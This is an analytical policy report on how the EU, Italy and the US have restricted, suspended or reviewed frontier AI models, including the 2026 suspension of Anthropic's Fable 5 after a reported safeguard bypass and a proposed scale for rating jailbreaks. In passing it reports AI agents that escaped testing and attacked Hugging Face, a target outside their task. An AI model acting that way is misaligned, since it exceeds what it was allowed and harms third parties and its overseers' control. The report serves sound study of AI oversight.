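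The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU, to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Chinese tests leave out most of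 these dangers.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual sums a computer performs). A common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The same model trained on 20 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10^25 and is above it.

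Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer knows the figure early and can't easily dispute it, but it is much less useful as a measure of danger. The Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, but not the extra computation that makes a model more capable during use. Exceeding the threshold therefore creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

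A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies book computing power well in advance, so they often know before training ends that they will reach the threshold.

The Act leaves the details of compliance to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way.

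Under the safety chapter, a signatory prepares a model report, similar to a safety case, before launch. The report describes the model, the risks the company looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

### Why the European system is not prior approval

The company must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day of the launch, but doesn't need anyone to accept it. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 working days later if it sends an interim report on time.

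Suppose a developer learns in January that a training run will pass 10^25 FLOP. It notifies the Commission within two weeks, finishes the model in April and launches it on 1 June. If it delivers the report that day, the AI Office can only start reading it when the model is already being released to the public. The model can stay on the market even if the office never finishes reading the report.

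The European system doesn't use notice-and-wait review either. The January notice starts no waiting period, unlike the US pre-release review, and the Commission has no deadline for objecting. When the powers took effect, Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. But the Act doesn't require the developer to delay the launch until such an evaluation ends.

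Supporters of this arrangement can fairly reply that the notice gives officials months to ask questions, that a company facing a fine has good reason to answer, and that a small office can't hold up every launch by falling behind. Its weakness is that the Commission depends on companies to tell it what is going on. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon in November that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) ("Brussels questions OpenAI and Anthropic again about AI incidents"). She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

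### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission can start by demanding documents and information, then evaluate the model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can go further and require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, whereas a recall also covers products people already have. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

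On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a journalist asked whether the Act was any use in such cases. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recalls"), notes that the Commission had not previously spoken publicly of a recall in connection with specific incidents. In practice, a recall could work only for a hosted model, by switching off European access.

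By late November 2026 the Commission had requested information from companies but had announced no restriction, withdrawal or recall. In late August it sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The Commission also sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had published no adequate summary of their training data. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that such requests always come first and that investigations could follow.

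The Act may not cover those incidents. The agents broke out during testing, and the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) think the exclusion puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The Commission could answer that a company's duty to manage systemic risk can't begin only at launch, especially if the company is testing a model already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the European system has the same gap for research that American drug law had in the thalidomide case.

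Nearly four months into enforcement, the Commission had sent letters, and campaigners want it to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, that calls for evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories also want the EU to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties currently depend on what companies declare about themselves. Before enforcement began, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI predicted that the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

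The office has reasons for caution besides timidity. It is new, and if a court overturned a recall, its power to order others would be weakened for years. Most leading models are also American. Soares recounts that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Withdrawing an American company's main product would be a much larger provocation than a fine.

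### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March the Italian data-protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited the leak and four other problems: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages, and ChatGPT produced false statements about real people.

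OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot for Italians without processing their data, so it blocked access from Italy, although the order did not ban the model itself or mention dangerous capabilities. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that get around internet blocks, and many users soon regained access.

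On 11 April the Garante published what OpenAI had to do to get the order suspended, with most of it due by 30 April.

- *Information.* OpenAI had to explain on its website how it processed data, and show this to Italian users before they signed up.
- *Legal basis.* It had to rely on users' consent or on its "legitimate interest", a separate ground in European law, instead of claiming that a contract with users justified the training.
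- *Correction and objection.* People, including those who had never used ChatGPT, needed a way to have false data corrected or erased and to object to the use of their data for training.
- *Age.* OpenAI had to add an age gate when the service returned, submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May, and have the system running by the end of September.
- *Publicity.* It had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

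ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023, four weeks after going offline. OpenAI had published privacy notices, added forms for objecting to data use and requesting erasure, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, welcomed these changes and reminded the company that it still had to introduce age verification and run a public information campaign.

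The pause ended quickly largely because an official could check most of these conditions by opening the website. OpenAI also knew exactly what it had to do and wanted its Italian users back. The harder question of whether it had been lawful to train the model on personal data was still unresolved when the service returned. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered a six-month information campaign, having found that OpenAI had lacked an adequate legal basis for the training and had failed to report the leak. OpenAI said it would appeal, calling the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the period. By then OpenAI had set up a European base in Dublin, so the Garante passed the remaining questions to the Irish regulator.

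### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Garante's second order, against DeepSeek, went very differently. In January 2025 the Chinese company became famous for R1, a cheap open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones on some tests. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what data they collected, whether they trained on it and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called this answer wholly insufficient, ordered them to stop processing Italians' data at once and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

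This time the Garante set no end date and published no conditions for lifting the order, since it could hardly negotiate with companies that denied it had any authority over them. Italians could apparently still use the chatbot. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false, which would have made little sense if nobody in Italy could use it. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, including in Italian, so the company was evidently willing to deal with an Italian regulator when it didn't have to halt its service.

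Neither proceeding affected R1's published weights. An Italian company could download them and run the model on its own computers without sending data to China, which would have met one of the Garante's main concerns. That outcome is satisfactory for a privacy regulator, but the same proceedings would have achieved nothing for a regulator worried about what the model could do.

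## The 18-day US suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States had no law designed for taking a dangerous AI model off the market. When officials became worried about one, they used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

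| Design choice | The directive of 12 June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary |
| Coverage | Access to either model by any foreign national, in any country |
| Trigger | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| Length | "Until further notice" |
| Default on expiry | No expiry |
| Exemptions | None at first; approved organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Exit condition | None published |

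### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners who defend important software. Fable 5 was for the public, and only its safeguards kept ordinary subscribers from using the abilities of Mythos 5. These safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests.

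Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials had also approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

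Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

Accounts of the next day contradict each other. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call in which Anthropic was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, but no further details. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that took effect immediately, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

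The directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many businesses had also built Anthropic's models into their own software, so a check at Anthropic's login page would have missed the people using the models indirectly. According to Mondaq, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect nationality data. A similar order in future might therefore shut out only foreigners.

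### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can send such a letter confidentially, without proposing a rule, inviting comments or hearing the company first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that it didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global (2026)). The bureau had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

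The 12 June letter relied on two legal grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert said Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second was a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia and certain other countries. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

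It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which BIS advised that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

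The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed in court. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a deemed export.

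The US government also used a rule about military intelligence in a few countries as the basis for a ban on every foreigner in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), however, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the authority plausible, because export law defines "technology" broadly enough that it arguably includes answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon. He added that a blanket ban would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters could stop such answers, which the two sides disputed.

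Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the directive a week later.

### What the bypass showed

David Sacks gave the administration's account on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated.

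Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. On 30 June it reported that it had tested at least eight other models, including some of its own much weaker ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It said that several found the same flaws and that all of them could write the one piece of code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The 12 June statement had not mentioned that code. Both posts give only Anthropic's side of the dispute, and the company had a large commercial interest in playing down the bypass.

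Some independent evidence supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes its contents as routine defensive work that any capable model must be able to do. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, and she reviewed Amazon's experiment without repeating it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls. The letter adds little on the technical point because, as Moussouris acknowledges, her colleagues had not read the report.

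The government has published no technical evidence for its view. Kessler told Congress that the directive was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, carries out such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the ban, but the only public account of CAISI's opinion is Anthropic's.

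The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's defence focused on what the bypass had produced, while officials worried about what a better one might produce, since Fable 5 contained the same model as Mythos 5 and someone had got past its safeguards within days. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Comparisons with weaker models don't settle that worry. Anthropic's better argument is that it had set its classifiers to block a good deal of harmless work, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach only low-risk tasks. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours without finding a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic said someone would probably find one eventually.

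### How the suspension ended

Nobody outside the government knew what Anthropic had to do to get the directive lifted. Lutnick had demanded a licence for every export "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Officials then suggested three different conditions. Sacks said the controls should end once Anthropic had fixed the bypass, which might have taken days, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reported. Another official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Officials also insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, but many security experts think no developer can build them.

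On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to lift the controls, how long this would take and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act, and requested an answer by 26 June.

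On that day Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to listed organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and kept the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, which made some sense because officials could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

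Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Moussouris had warned that any fix would hinder defenders in this way.

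Anthropic made four commitments to the government.

- *Early access.* For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, designated agencies can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- *Information.* Anthropic will investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
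- *Research.* It will set up teams to work on shared priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- *A common standard.* It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter also recorded Anthropic's promise to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

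The classifier was the only thing Anthropic did or promised that directly addressed the bypass Amazon had found. Most of the commitments concern future models. Outsiders had no published list of conditions like the one Italy's regulator set for ChatGPT, so they can't tell whether Anthropic met a safety standard or reached a political settlement.

### A scale for rating bypasses

Because of the dispute, Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to judge how serious a bypass is. It began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners ("jailbreak" is the usual term for a bypass). After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early version that scores each bypass on four criteria.

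| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do as much | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

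The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been rated severe, because no other tool could find it. The same bypass would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's bypass would also score at or near zero if Anthropic's description of it is right.

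The scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools. Once several companies sell models with the same dangerous ability, a bypass of any one of them rates as minor, even though attackers would still be far more capable than before any of the models came out. A government that relied on the scale would need another way to judge that combined risk. The draft also does not set the level at which a government should suspend a model, which was the main point in dispute that June.

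### Speed and standards

The case for acting fast is that an attacker may need only hours, while ordinary rulemaking takes months. Officials feared attacks on the financial system, among other things, and they could reverse a mistaken suspension of a hosted model much more easily than a successful attack. They had also asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before forcing it to. China and Europe had reasoned similarly when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Even Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though under a transparent process set out in law.

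CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the suspension hurt the people who defend computer networks, some of whom had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did. The suspension also made foreign customers wary of American models. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare.

Many critics objected less to the government having this power than to how it used it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result a licensing regime of the worst kind, imposed after release and without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that such volatility undercut efforts to govern AI internationally. The lack of a standard also made the government's motives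 hard to judge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as vindicating the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, while Sacks denied that the two were connected. A published test that applied equally to OpenAI and Google would have made his denial easier to believe.

A regulator can act quickly and still follow standards, as the FDA does with its clinical holds on drug trials. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control for any model that has them.

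Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". President Trump had set up voluntary reviews by executive order on 2 June, and a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate with them. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't cooperate.

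## US government review of models before release

The voluntary reviews that came up at Kessler's hearing are based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the suspension. The order invites AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release and sets no penalty for refusing. That month OpenAI held back a new model at the White House's request, before officials had written any procedure for the reviews. They finished the procedure in August and kept it secret.

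| Design choice | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
| --- | --- |
| Who decides | The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered; the developer decides on release |
| Coverage | Models above a classified level of cyber capability |
| Trigger | The developer's own approach to the government |
| Length | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Default on expiry | Not stated, though nothing in the order forbids release |
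| Exemptions | None needed, since any developer may stay out |
| Exit condition | None published |

### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the review. They had to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers. A developer can request this decision during the model's development.

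The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order has no criteria for choosing these partners.

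The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, and the order doesn't limit the time in between. It also leaves open what happens if the government is still testing on day 30. Presumably the developer can go ahead, because it never needed permission. On paper, this arrangement is weaker than notice-and-wait review, in which the authority can object. A final clause rules out using the section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

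The 30-day review period was a compromise between the 90 days allowed in a May draft and the 14 days that some in the industry reportedly wanted. Trump abandoned the 90-day draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and an early unsigned version would have made the reviews compulsory. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the final scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or if the review was too short to find the risks.

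### The staged release of GPT-5.6

*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported on 25 June that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cited a source who said that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model on a par with Mythos. Anthropic's two models were still offline at the time.

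OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies the next day. The Information obtained a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public account, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, was milder. It said the company had told the government which partners were taking part, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. Altman didn't object to the testing itself but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

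OpenAI's test results give some idea of what may have worried officials. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level in its own safety rules. The company added that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

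On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with executives. But a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

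A week later, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that officials were now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company had previously kept its own list of partners for its cyber models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as part of a government programme called Gold Eagle. The White House again called participation voluntary.

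Officials completed the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. They would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. The White House does not seem to have released it since.

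On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. The agencies advise companies to limit what agents can reach, prepare ways to shut them down and report incidents to the government. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a company should start or resume a training run or a deployment only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The company therefore makes the decision, as it formally does under the order.

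### How a voluntary review can become binding

A president probably could not have created a licensing system by order alone. Just Security argues that he would have needed an existing law to base it on or a new one from Congress, and that courts would otherwise have blocked it quickly. The government can't require a company to get a permit before launching a model, but it can still try to suspend the model afterward. Section 5 of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, so the clause against licensing does not limit the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic.

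A company deciding whether to cooperate has to compare the cost of waiting with the risk of a suspension. Suppose the full review costs it 30 days, and a launch without review has a probability *p* of leading to a suspension of *D* days. Counting only lost days, waiting is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *D* > 30

In June, Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, counting the day between the end of the suspension and the model's return. Even if a shutdown of that length were certain, it would be shorter than the full review, so the threat must be effective mostly for other reasons. One is that Anthropic had no idea in June how large *D* would be. Another is that a suspension cuts off customers who have already built the model into their work and may choose another supplier next time. The review may also delay a release by less than 30 days, since a company can use part of the time for its own final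 tests.

The framework's design adds further pressure. The newsletter post *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, by hightechir, notes that the test is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Companies that take part also get a say in which partners receive a model early, which may be worth money to them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only and that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

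The counterargument is that companies still decide whether to take part. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI said it accepted the limited preview because this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. The order contains no fine for staying out. Commerce suspended Anthropic's models over a reported bypass before the review existed, so the suspension was not a penalty for skipping it. A company might also have its own reasons for releasing a powerful model in stages, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos model in April.

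This reply is right about the law, but it doesn't explain why Altman told his staff that the government was approving customers one by one. The clearest evidence that reviews are voluntary in practice would be a company that declined one, launched a covered model and suffered no consequences. Until that happens, a careful company will probably treat a request from the White House as an instruction. The pressure is weaker on developers of open-weight models, because officials would have to act before the launch, when they may not know that the model exists.

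### What a cyber test leaves out

Starting with cyber capability makes sense because Mythos had made it the most urgent worry, the NSA has long experience with it, and testers can check whether an attack on a computer system works. But the order's test does not cover help with biological or chemical weapons, so a model that gives dangerous advice on a pathogen would not count as a covered model if it fell below the cyber threshold.

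Capability tests also don't show whether a model stays within its instructions. Skill alone doesn't explain why the agents that hacked Hugging Face that summer attacked a target outside their test. The attack also happened before any release, while the order gives the government access only shortly before a model goes to partners.

De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that tests of single models are also limited, because risk increasingly comes from systems in which several models call on one another, share memory and use tools. An agent that can do little by itself may do more harm if another agent gives it a password. De Mooy doesn't expect the review to solve this problem, but wants the government to acknowledge it and eventually assess whole systems, including the tools and data they can access.

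### What secrecy does to fairness

The government has a reason to keep its test secret, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses most worry the NSA. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that the government has for decades published export thresholds for encryption and computing hardware while keeping its methods of assessment secret, so a developer could work out its duties in advance. She wants the same for AI, along with a fixed time limit on the review. When the time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific law and stated their grounds. The developer would also get written reasons and could appeal to another authority.

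The White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies in August and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. A small developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell investors whether its next model will face a month's delay.

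The choice of partners is also open to favouritism. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations have access and that there are no published criteria for joining them. A bank on the list can use the newest model to look for holes in its software while a competitor waits. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the process against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one party's national committee early access before an election and refusing it to the other. Neither offers evidence that this has happened, but the list and the reasons behind it are secret, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

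The public also cannot rely on the government's civilian testers for information. The former CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported, citing two former officials, that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre the extra money it needs. It has $10 million a year and no permanent director.

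### Whether foreign governments can test the same models

Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments, because nobody outside the process can tell. The published order doesn't forbid such sharing or limit "trusted partners" to Americans. But the June directive, which at first made no exception for a friendly government's testers, shows how quickly that could change.

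A foreign agency can buy access to a hosted model after its public launch, like any other customer, but the public version has safeguards that hide part of what the model can do. To measure its full ability, testers need a version with the safeguards switched off, which only the developer can supply. Companies may hesitate to supply it if they think the US government might object.

Keeping foreign testers out would hurt the United States too. CAISSI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press, so the British may well find dangers that the Americans lack the staff to look for. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own AI security institute, LawAI reports. Governments that rely on American models can't see what an unpublished American review checked or found, so it is a poor substitute for their own tests.

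### The White House accord and the state laws

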